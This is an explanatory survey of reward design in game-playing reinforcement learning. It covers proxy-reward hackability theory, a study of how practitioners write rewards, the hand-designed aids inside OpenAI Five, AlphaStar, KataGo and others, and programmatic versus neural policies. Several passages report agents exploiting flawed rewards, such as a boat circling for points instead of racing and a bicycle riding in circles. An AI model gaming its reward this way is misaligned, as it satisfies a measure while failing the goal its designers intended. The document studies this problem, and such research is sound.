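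The researchers made all nine proxies faulty on purpose, so five failures out of nine isn't an estimate of how often rewards fail in practice. The insulin result is debatable. The larger networks kept the patient safer but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only because the "true" reward was the expected cost of treatment. The traffic results are the most convincing, because nobody would want a car to stay on the ramp forever.

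### Why a safe proxy is so hard to find

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is guaranteed to be safe. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A true reward and a proxy are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

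If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic then earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth less, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, none of the eight possible sets of rooms earns more than a set that is worth more, so the proxy is not hackable even though it omits the kitchen.

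This safety disappears if the robot can choose at random. Suppose it cleans all three rooms with probability 0.4 and otherwise does nothing. On average, this policy is worth 1.2 under the true reward and 0.8 under the proxy. Always cleaning only the attic is worth 1 under both. The proxy therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

The same method works in almost every case. It mixes the best policy with the worst, choosing the best with probability λ. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the true and proxy returns both rise steadily from their lowest values to their highest. Any other policy therefore has the same true return as one mixture and the same proxy return as a possibly different one. Cleaning only the attic matches the mixture with λ = 1/3 under the true reward and λ = 1/2 under the proxy. Any mixture between those values, such as λ = 0.4, is better than the attic policy under the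 true reward and worse under the proxy. The two rewards avoid such disagreements only if each policy matches the same mixture under both, in which case they rank all policies identically.

The only unhackable proxies are therefore a constant reward, from which the agent learns nothing, and a reward that ranks every policy exactly as the true one does. Potential-based shaping gives a reward of the second kind, because it adds the same amount to every policy's total reward. Skalse and colleagues proved the same limit on unhackable proxies for agents that randomize separately at each step, though the proof is harder. The limit holds even if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. But for a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

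The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference between them is tiny or training would never produce either one. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if its reward undervalues that outcome. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts that proxy as hackable only if the best policy for it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. This is closer to what a designer worries about, but it depends on the choice of reference policy.

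### How people write rewards in practice

Most designers choose a reward by trying one, training an agent and changing the numbers if they don't like the result. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward this way.

The researchers then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design a reward in an hour. The task was a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The aim is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

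A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise encodes this task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants shaped the reward, and 53% submitted one that failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each reward directly, so bad luck in training can't explain the failures. Many of these rewards were right for only some layouts. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid with them in opposite corners.

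One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking for ever, because the agent then collects 0.3 on every step and never risks the −1, even though the numbers look reasonable as a ranking of situations. The bicycle's designers had made much the same mistake. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each situation was, and only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time.

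Trial and error also tends to fit the reward to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had already tried a different reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With a deep version of Q-learning, one of them got about 138,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training games from a reward they dropped, and about 1,000 from the one they submitted.

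A larger experiment without people also found that a reward that works well in one training setup may not work well in another. Booth and colleagues trained simple Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the real task. They then changed the discount factor or the size of the learning steps and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Across four algorithms, using 107 rewards that participants had written, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Each score was an average of only ten runs, so some of this disagreement is probably noise. But when the researchers repeated the most extreme cases up to 1,000 times, the differences remained.

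These results come from one small game, and an hour is not long. Still, rewards for real games need far more than four numbers, and designers usually can't calculate the best policy to check them against. The results also matter when comparing learning methods. If a team tunes a reward for its own algorithm and then trains a rival on it, the rival may lose because of the reward. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and measures success, and another that helps the agent learn. Contests like the microRTS competition effectively do this, since they score agents by wins, however the agents were trained.

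### Do hand-written rules avoid the problem?

A rule-based agent follows the designer's rules directly, with no optimizer in between. If the three rules for the two-room maze sent the agent to the door before it had the key, it would stand in front of a locked door, and the designer would see the mistake in one test game. A rule-based boat would circle the lagoon only if somebody had programmed it to.

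But mistakes in hand-written code aren't always that visible, as the Chinook team found when it tested its evaluation function. Programmers also work towards proxies, as some NetHack entrants did with the median score. And when an automatic procedure tunes the numbers in a hand-written program, that procedure is itself an optimizer. This did no harm in Tetris because the tuning maximized the number of lines cleared, which was what the researchers wanted.

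An advantage of hand-written rules is that the search is much smaller and is done by someone who knows the purpose. A programmer tries perhaps dozens of variants and can recognize that a boat circling a lagoon isn't racing. Training may go through millions of small changes, judged only by the reward. People can still choose to exploit a bad measure, but they are less likely to do it by accident.

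### Are these just bugs?

Ng and colleagues called the well-known shaping failures "bugs" and traced them to shaping rewards that were not potential-based. On this view, the bicycle and soccer agents failed only because their designers were careless.

Later soccer rewards include sensible fixes that largely stop agents from collecting extra reward by repeating the same actions. *Diversity is Strength* (2023) gives 0.2 for gaining possession and −0.2 for losing it, so an agent gains nothing overall by losing the ball and winning it back. The game used in *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* has an optional bonus of 0.1 for reaching each of ten regions nearer the opponent's goal. An agent can collect each region's bonus only once per game, so going back and forth adds nothing. If it scores, it receives any bonuses it hasn't yet collected, so it has no reason to detour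 through the remaining regions.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics still use direct bonuses, which lack the guarantee of the 1999 theorem, although Parr says that everybody changed how they did shaping after it. Designing these bonuses can take a lot of judgement. The humanoid soccer player in *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) has separate hand-weighted rewards for skills such as kicking and trapping, and only the rewards for the skill in use are switched on. Otherwise the agent would be rewarded for speeding the ball up and slowing it down at the same time.

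The "bug" reply is weaker when the main objective is wrong, as it was for the boat and the merging cars. Care alone was also not enough for the participants in Booth and colleagues' study, who had training, a simple game and only four numbers to choose. A designer can easily correct the reward after watching the boat circle, but foreseeing the circling is hard. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that tests on weaker agents may not reveal such behavior.

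OpenAI suggested relying less on a written reward. An agent that imitated human players would finish the race because nearly all of them do, and a small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. An agent trained on many racing games might also infer that finishing matters, but OpenAI warned that it could carry over the wrong lesson, for example that driving off the road is never very serious.

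Better learning algorithms also reduce the need for shaping. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) reports that, about 20 years after the circling bicycle, researchers trained a single agent to balance and ride to the target without any shaping. In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents that saw only through their own cameras learned to search for the ball, although they were not directly rewarded for finding it. Rewarding fewer intermediate steps means fewer proxies that can go wrong, but the designer still has to choose the right final objective. For the boat, that would have meant rewarding its finishing position and ignoring the targets, though the much sparser reward would have been harder to learn from.

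## How much hand design stayed inside the famous learned agents?

A reward given only for winning is even harder to learn from in games much larger than a boat race, so most of the teams behind the most famous learned agents kept a lot of hand design in the reward, the training data or the practice games. Several teams also ran *ablations*, experiments that remove one component of a system to measure what it contributed. Many of these runs were too short to show whether a component made the final agent stronger or only helped it reach the same strength sooner.

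### Rewards and scripts in OpenAI Five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Each player controls one hero, who gets stronger by collecting gold and experience. After learning by self-play over ten months, OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. The matches used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

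A game lasts about 20,000 of the agent's steps, so a reward for winning gives very little information about any one of them. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the team instead listed events that human players generally consider good or bad and gave each a number. They did this once, at the start of the project, and made only minor changes later. Some of the rewards were:

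| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | One hero |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | One hero |

Killing an enemy brings a lot of gold and experience, which also earn rewards, so the designers subtracted 0.6 for each kill to keep the total reasonable. They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, because heroes become so powerful that late events would otherwise dominate training. A barracks has a base reward of 6, but after 40 minutes it is worth 6 × 0.6⁴, or about 0.8, while winning is still worth 5.

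A setting called *team spirit*, written τ, controls how far teammates share their rewards. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

$$r = (1-\tau)\,\rho + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Suppose one hero gains 100 gold, which is worth a reward of 0.6, and the other four gain nothing, so the team average is 0.12. With τ at 0, that hero receives the full 0.6. With τ at 0.5, it receives 0.36 and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.12. The aim is for the team to win, which is a reason to set τ to 1, but rewarding a hero for other heroes' actions makes it harder for it to learn which of its own actions helped. In the ablation, a τ of 0 worked best at the very start of training, and about 0.5 worked best a little later.

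The designers modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but Berner and colleagues point out that the guarantee of that method does not apply because, for example, a hero keeps the reward for gold after losing the gold. An accident also showed that the shaped reward did not always match the chance of winning. While fixing a bug, a team member set 128 leftover parameters in the network to zero, and the new version won about 55% of games against the old one. The researchers think training had missed this improvement because it left the shaped reward about the same.

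During play, hand-written rules still determined which items a hero bought and kept ready for use, the order in which its abilities improved, and how the courier that delivers items moved. The team had started with a small set of learned actions and gradually added more. Each addition took engineering work, and sometimes the agent quickly learned never to use the new action. The researchers expected the agent to become stronger if it learned the remaining decisions, but they stopped adding actions once it was superhuman.

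In a smaller experiment, OpenAI also rewarded only wins and losses. On their rating scale, random play scores 0, their hand-written bot scores about 100, and the version that beat the champions scores 254. A gap of 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80% of games. The agent trained without shaping reached 155, so it beat the hand-written bot consistently, but it learned much more slowly than the shaped version and played the early game worse. Shaping clearly saved training time, but the experiment was too small to show whether an agent could have reached champion level without it.

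At one stage all five heroes began moving around as a group, which gave up resources elsewhere on the map. The designers assigned heroes to areas and added a shaped reward that penalized them for leaving, but a later ablation showed little benefit.

### Human games in AlphaStar

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, had a much simpler main reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Most of its human knowledge came from recorded games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why the agent needed these recordings. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will at first use aircraft badly and lose more often, so training will discourage it from trying them. Random exploration is extremely unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps that make aircraft worthwhile.

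The team first trained a network to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players. Imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning then improved it, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation policy. In some training games, the agent also received a reward for following the build order (the first 20 buildings and units made) from a human game. This reward depended on how many changes would turn the agent's build order into the human one. According to Google DeepMind (2019), training in the full system started only from agents that had learned by imitation.

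The researchers tested these uses of human data on one map, with both sides playing the same race out of the game's three. A bot that does nothing has a rating of 0.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Same, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| Same, with human build orders and other strategy statistics | 1,540 |

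The agent without human data was weaker than the game's "very easy" bot, which scored 418. Plain reinforcement learning after imitation added only 84 points, and most of the later gain came from keeping the agent close to human play while it trained. By the usual Elo formula, the version in the last row should score about 95% against the one with imitation and plain reinforcement learning.

These results are strong evidence that human games helped within the experiment's limit of 10 billion steps, but an agent trained without them might have caught up eventually. In Go, AlphaGo Zero overtook a network trained on human games within a day. One likely reason is that AlphaGo Zero could learn from its own search, which AlphaStar did not have.

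People also designed AlphaStar's opponents. Agents that train only against themselves can cycle through strategies, learning to beat the last one and then forgetting how to beat an earlier one. The team trained some agents solely to find weaknesses in the main agents, which raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693. Adding agents that looked for weaknesses shared by the whole population raised it to 1,824.

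AlphaStar's designers limited how many actions it could take per minute to make matches against people fairer. Loosening the limit made the agent weaker, possibly because it then spent its training perfecting control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies.

### What Go knowledge was worth to KataGo

AlphaGo Zero removed the hand-made Go features from its input. KataGo, an open-source program that also starts from random play and uses no human games, put some of them back. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, with about a fiftieth of the computation ELF OpenGo used.

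KataGo's input marks stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder. It also gives each group's number of liberties (empty points next to the group), up to three, and the areas that are safe even if their owner never plays there again. During training, the network also has to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board at the end. These extra things to predict are called *auxiliary targets*.

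Wu explains that predicting ownership helps locate the network's mistakes. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the game's result is only a single piece of information about the whole board, and doesn't show which part was misjudged. The ownership prediction will be badly wrong in that corner and roughly right elsewhere, so training mainly corrects the network's judgement of that corner.

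This is a safer way to add knowledge than a bonus for territory. The ownership target doesn't reward KataGo for owning points, so unlike the soccer agent that collected touches, KataGo has no incentive to collect territory at the expense of winning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of how specially trained opponents can defeat KataGo, confirms that the program doesn't use its ownership predictions to choose moves.

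Wu removed one component at a time in runs of about two days:

| Component removed | Specific to Go? | Elo lost | Training time needed for the same strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching thoroughly on only some moves, to fit in more games | No | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Forcing some search of unlikely moves, then leaving the bad ones out of the training data | No | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Layers that combine information from the whole board | No | 176 | 1.60 times |
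| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | Yes | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Go features and two small shortcuts for ending games | Yes | 161 | 1.55 times |

Multiplying the last column gives a speed-up of about 3.6 times from the general improvements and 2.6 times from the Go-specific ones. Both figures are rough, because the effects may not multiply exactly and the gains from some of the general improvements were still growing when the runs ended. The Go knowledge clearly helped, but AlphaZero became superhuman without it, so the main benefit was probably shorter training. Wu argues that such features are far from obsolete, despite AlphaZero's success without them.

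### Finding treasure and diamonds

In some games, any reward is hard to find. Learning algorithms failed for years at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the player explores a maze of rooms and collects keys, because points are so rare. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, made great progress with an algorithm called Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of situations it has reached. It picks one, returns to it by reloading a saved copy of the game, tries random actions from there, and adds anything new to the archive. Once it has found high-scoring routes, a second stage trains a network to reproduce them in a version of the game with random disturbances.

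The algorithm encounters far too many situations to store separately, so it groups similar ones together, and the designer has to decide what "similar" means. The general version shrinks the screen to a coarse picture and treats matching pictures as the same situation. The other version groups situations using facts about the game: the room, the character's position, the level and the keys. For the Atari game Pitfall, it uses only the room and position.

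| Game | Average human | Coarse pictures | Facts about the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 6,954 | 102,571 |

Using coarse pictures of the screen, Go-Explore scored about nine times as much as an average human at Montezuma's Revenge. Giving it a few facts about the game raised that score another fortyfold, past the human record of 1.2 million. Part of the gain came from also using the character's position to favour places whose neighbours the algorithm had not yet visited. Some of the gap may also depend on how long the searches ran, because in the first version of the work, *Go-Explore* (2019), the searches with and without these facts were both still finding new rooms when the researchers stopped them.

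The same knowledge can be useless in another part of the system. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf. Go-Explore used a hand-made description of the situation to organize its archive and quickly succeeded. A competing algorithm used the same description to give a bonus for unfamiliar situations, but in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's search used, it never received the reward for shelving the object.

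Collecting a diamond in Minecraft is a similar problem, because the player must first gather materials and make a series of tools in a randomly generated world. Experienced people take about 20 minutes. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues used a general algorithm called Dreamer. It learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow each action, and improves its policy on 16-step sequences generated by this model. Every Dreamer agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps of play, without human recordings or a curriculum. The other algorithms they tested got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

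The designers still gave Dreamer some help. The agent received sparse rewards along a sequence of 12 items, so it didn't have to find the whole route from a reward for diamonds alone. The designers also made blocks easier to break. Players normally break a block by holding down a key, which is difficult for a policy that samples each action from a probability distribution. If breaking a block took three seconds, or 60 steps, a policy that kept holding the key with 95% probability at each step would succeed on the first try only about 5% of the time. Hafner and colleagues borrowed this change from earlier work and don't report results without it or without the intermediate rewards.

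Dreamer needed no human data, unlike an earlier agent, VPT, and it trained on one GPU for nine days, whereas VPT used 720 GPUs. However, the two tasks were not identical. VPT learned from recordings of people's keyboard and mouse actions, while Dreamer used the set of actions from a research competition. Dreamer's main result also counts agents that found a diamond at any point during training, which is easier than finding one in most games.

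### Fair racing in Gran Turismo

In the other games, winning was the whole goal. A racing driver also has to behave acceptably, but the rules about that are vague, and human stewards decide who caused a collision and whether it deserves a penalty. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sony's agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, learned to race in a realistic driving game. Its basic reward was for progress along the track, and the designers added other terms to address particular problems.

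| Problem | Designers' response |
|---|---|
| The agent could follow a fast opponent and collect progress rewards without trying to pass | A reward for gaining ground on opponents, with an equal penalty for losing it |
| Cutting corners could earn extra progress | No progress reward off the track, and a penalty that increased with speed |
| Penalties based on who was to blame for a collision produced driving that stewards found much too aggressive | A penalty for every collision, whoever caused it |
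| A larger collision penalty made the agent very timid on the fastest track | An extra penalty there for unsporting collisions only |

Blame was the hardest part to specify. The designers had more trouble the more closely they tried to model it, so they chose a cruder rule that was stricter than the real one. The reward for passing was easier to get right. The agent lost as much reward by dropping back as it gained by overtaking, so it couldn't build up reward by repeatedly doing both, as the bicycle agent had by riding in circles.

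The ablations show that the reward terms served two purposes. Lap times got worse without the penalty for leaving the track, and racing results suffered without the reward for passing, so these terms helped the agent drive well. Removing parts of the collision penalty made the agent notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged it much too unsportsmanlike. A better learning algorithm would still have needed that penalty because it was part of the goal.

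Much design also went into the training races. An agent that had practised only against the game's slower built-in drivers was too aggressive, while one that had practised against an aggressive opponent became less competitive. A retired competitive driver chose important situations for the agent to practise, such as using an opponent's slipstream to overtake. A committee then chose which trained policies would race. For the longest race, the team used one policy for the chaotic start and wrote a rule that switched to a faster one after 2,100 metres.

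A team of four top drivers beat four copies of the agent by 86 points to 70 in July 2021 and lost the rematch by 104 to 52 in October. Between the races, the designers changed the training, the network's size, the rewards and the practice opponents, so the reversal doesn't show how much any one change contributed.

### What removing the help cost

| System | What people supplied | Form of knowledge | Result of removing it |
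|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Rewards for gold, kills, buildings and so on | Reward | Much slower learning; effect on final strength unknown |
| OpenAI Five | Penalties for leaving an assigned area | Reward | Little difference |
| OpenAI Five | Rules for buying items, improving abilities and moving the courier | Script | Not tested |
| AlphaStar | Recorded human games | Data and reward | Very weak play after the same amount of training |
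| KataGo | Go features; ownership and score targets | Features and training targets | About 1.6 times the training time for each |
| Go-Explore | Room, position, level and keys | Features for exploration | Score about 40 times lower in Montezuma's Revenge |
| Gran Turismo Sophy | Collision penalties | Reward | Unacceptable driving |
| Dreamer | Rewards along a sequence of items; easier block breaking | Reward and environment | Not reported |

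Few of the moves in these systems came from hand-written rules, with OpenAI Five's shopping and courier rules the main exception. Most of the hand design was in the reward and the training conditions, including what the agent practised, whom it played and which human games it copied. This was a real change from AutoAscend or Deep Blue because training could find moves that no designer had thought of, but the agents still depended on people who knew the game well.

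The evidence that hand-designed help was necessary for final strength is weaker. KataGo's ablations measure training time, and AlphaZero had already reached superhuman play without the Go-specific parts. Removing hand-designed parts hurt AlphaStar and Go-Explore much more, but those results come from runs of limited length. Ablations also tend to remove one component at a time, so they can miss the value of two aids that do the same job.

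There is also good evidence that learned agents can do without some hand design. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero each dropped some human input and beat the program before it. OpenAI Five barely needed its area penalties, and Dreamer succeeded at a task where earlier agents had relied on human data or a curriculum. These cases show that an aid can be essential to one learning algorithm and unnecessary for a better one. They are weaker evidence that the aids did harm, because AlphaGo Zero and Dreamer also changed the learning method.

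Newer agents have not always used less human input. Dreamer 4, the successor described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), starts from recordings of human contractors playing Minecraft, and a sequence of prompts guides it through the intermediate tasks on the way to diamonds. It then practises inside its world model, and this practice improves on imitation most at the hardest steps.

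## Does a readable program generalise better than a trained network?

In the famous learned agents, neural networks chose nearly all the moves, however much people had contributed to the rewards and practice games. Designers can also restrict the policy itself by requiring training to produce a readable program. Between 2018 and 2021, several research teams reported that such programs handled unfamiliar race tracks and mazes much better than networks did. A 2025 re-examination found that much of the difference came from the networks' inputs and the behaviour their rewards encouraged.

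### Searching for a program that can drive

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues searched for programs to drive a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. Each program reads 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration. There are too many possible programs to search blindly, so the researchers wrote a small programming language and a *sketch*, which limits the search to programs of a certain shape. Their sketch allowed if-then-else branches, each ending in a PID controller, a standard engineering formula that keeps a quantity near a target by combining the present error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error.

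In plainer notation, one program they found for the acceleration is:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:  target = 0.44
else:                                           target = 0.40

acceleration =  3.97 × (target − engine speed now)
             +  0.01 × (sum of the last five errors)
             + 48.79 × (engine speed one step ago − engine speed now)
```

If the car is off the centre line and its engine speed has been steady at 0.38, the error is 0.02 and the formula gives an acceleration of about 0.08. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.37 to 0.38, the last term contributes −0.49 and the total is about −0.41, so the car eases off before it overshoots the target. The program uses only two of the 29 sensors. The branch seems to matter little, since positions on the track run from −1 to 1 and the car can rarely be within 0.001 of the centre. On the easier of the two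 training tracks, the best program without any branches was only 0.04 seconds a lap slower.

A trained network guided the search. A small change to a program can make its reward jump unpredictably, so the reward alone is a poor guide to which program to try next. The researchers therefore trained a network to drive first, and then looked for a program e that imitated the network N by minimising

$$d(e, N) = \sum_{h \in H} \lVert e(h) - N(h) \rVert$$

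Here H is a set of recorded sensor histories, and e(h) and N(h) are the actions that the program and the network choose after history h. In each round, the algorithm lists programs similar to the current one, tunes their numbers and keeps the one whose actions best match the network's. It then drives a lap with that program and adds the new histories to H, along with the network's action for each. Without these additions, a program that drifted slightly off the network's racing line would have no examples of how to recover. The rounds continue until the program's reward stops improving.

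Without the sketch, or without the added histories, 12 hours of searching found no program that could finish a lap. Without the network, the search found a program for the easier track that took about twice as long to finish a lap, and none for the harder track. The resulting program is short, but much of the knowledge in it came from the network and the people who wrote the sketch.

### The case for programs

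The network was faster on the tracks where it had trained. Its laps took 54 seconds on the easier track, against 62 for the program, and 1:50 on the harder one, against 2:39. But on four new tracks of comparable difficulty, the program finished every race and the network crashed in every one. The program also coped better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors it relied on each failed at random half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, while the network drove 21.

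Verma and colleagues thought the sketch worked as a regularizer, preventing the search from fitting the training track too closely. The program also steered more gently, with a standard deviation in steering of 0.13 on the easier track, against 0.60 for the network.

In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made a similar case in KAREL, a grid world where an agent walks around, picks up markers and puts them down. Programs could use loops, conditions and a few perceptions, such as whether the square ahead is clear. Their system, LEAPS, learned without expert demonstrations. They generated 50,000 random programs and trained a network to encode each one as a list of numbers, so that programs that behaved similarly had similar lists. They then used the cross-entropy method, which had also worked well in Tetris, to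 search for the list whose program earned the most reward.

LEAPS found programs for climbing a staircase on a 12-by-12 grid and for escaping an 8-by-8 maze. Both programs also scored perfectly on 100-by-100 grids, where the networks scored almost nothing. The staircase result makes sense because a loop that climbs one step at a time until it reaches the goal doesn't depend on the number of steps.

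Inala and colleagues (2020) used state machines, which switch between a few fixed actions, to drive a car out of a parking space. One policy drives forward and left until the car is too close to the one in front, then backward and right, and repeats this until the car is clear. They trained the policies on wide gaps and tested them on narrower ones.

The KAREL results already gave some reasons to doubt that readable programs generalise better. One of the policies that failed on the large maze was a decision tree, which is also a readable program. LEAPS itself did much worse on some large grids. The network that saw the whole grid took an input of fixed size, so it could not be moved to a larger grid. Trivedi and colleagues retrained it from scratch on the large grids, so its score of 0 there shows that it failed to learn and is not evidence about transfer.

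### Slower cars

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the TORCS networks crashed because they had learned to drive too fast for tracks with sharper turns. The reward at each step was

$$r = \beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1, and Rajabpour and colleagues trained new networks with β = 0.5. Every term is proportional to speed, so β sets how far the car can stray before driving faster stops paying. For a car pointing straight along the track, the reward is V(β − |d|). If d is 0.6, going faster increases the reward when β is 1 and reduces it when β is 0.5.

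| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 | Networks with β = 0.5 that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | crashed at 1,608 m | 1:48 | 10 of those 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed at 1,902 m | 1:54 | 9 of those 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crashed at 1,688 m | 3:13 | 4 of those 4 |
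| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed at 3,232 m | 2:46 | 4 of those 4 |

Most networks that learned to complete their training track could also complete the new ones. The four that learned Aalborg were faster than the program on all three tracks in their group, so a network could transfer without driving as slowly as the program.

This is good evidence that networks can transfer in TORCS, but weaker evidence about how reliably they do so. More than half of the new networks never learned their training track. If we count those as failures, only a third of the networks trained on CG-Speedway-1 could finish CG Track 2. The figures for the program and for β = 1 come from the 2018 paper, so the old and new networks may differ in more than the reward. That paper used three models of each, which is a small sample because the simulator doesn't give identical results even with a fixed random seed, according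 to *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

### Less to look at

In KAREL, Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same local perceptions that the programs used, plus its own last action, which replaces a more complicated memory. An agent partway along a staircase may perceive the same thing whether it is going up or down, but it can use its last action to work out its direction.

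Each cell below gives the average score on the small training grid, then on the 100-by-100 grid. The network with a learned memory, from Trivedi and colleagues, had the same local perceptions.

| Task | LEAPS program | Network with learned memory | Small network with last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb a staircase | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.13, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.04 | 1.00, 1.00 |
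| Add markers to marked squares | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.63, 0.15 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Visit the four corners | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.36, 0.37 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harvest every square | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.02 | 0.59, 0.04 |

The small network transferred perfectly on four tasks out of five. It only equalled LEAPS on two of these, the staircase and the maze, but was far ahead on the other two. The small number of possible inputs helps to explain this transfer. The network gets four yes-or-no perceptions and one of five last actions, so it can receive at most 16 × 5 = 80 different inputs, whatever the size of the grid. A large maze that the agent has never seen therefore gives it almost no new inputs. A rule like "follow the right-hand wall" is easy to learn from these inputs and works at any size.

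Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) offer a theory of this effect in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is the children's game of "hot and cold" on an infinite grid, where the agent is told only whether its last step took it closer to the goal. An agent that memorises a good move for every square has no learned move for squares it hasn't visited, but one that sorts its history into eight directions of travel can practise three steps from the goal and then find it from any distance. Mustakim and Lehnert derive a limit on how much an agent can lose in new tasks. The limit shrinks as the agent distinguishes fewer situations, provided it doesn't merge situations that need different treatment. The argument applies whether the policy is a program or a network.

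Seeing less also hurt performance on the small harvesting task, where the network that saw the whole grid scored 0.90, well above anything with local perceptions. Local perceptions weren't enough for transfer, since the network with a learned memory had them too and mostly failed. Rajabpour and colleagues changed the type of network, tried 216 combinations of training settings, and trained from every possible starting arrangement where they could, so we can't tell how much each change helped. They also trained 30 small networks, whereas the results for LEAPS and the older networks come from five runs each.

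### Parking and wide corridors

In PARKING, neither state machines nor networks reliably handled gaps narrower than those used in training. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks with gaps of 12 to 13.5 units between the parked cars, then tested them with gaps of 11 to 12. The state machines solved 26% of the training situations and 16% of the narrower ones, while the networks solved 86% and 18%. The networks' success rate fell much further, but they still solved slightly more of the narrower situations on average.

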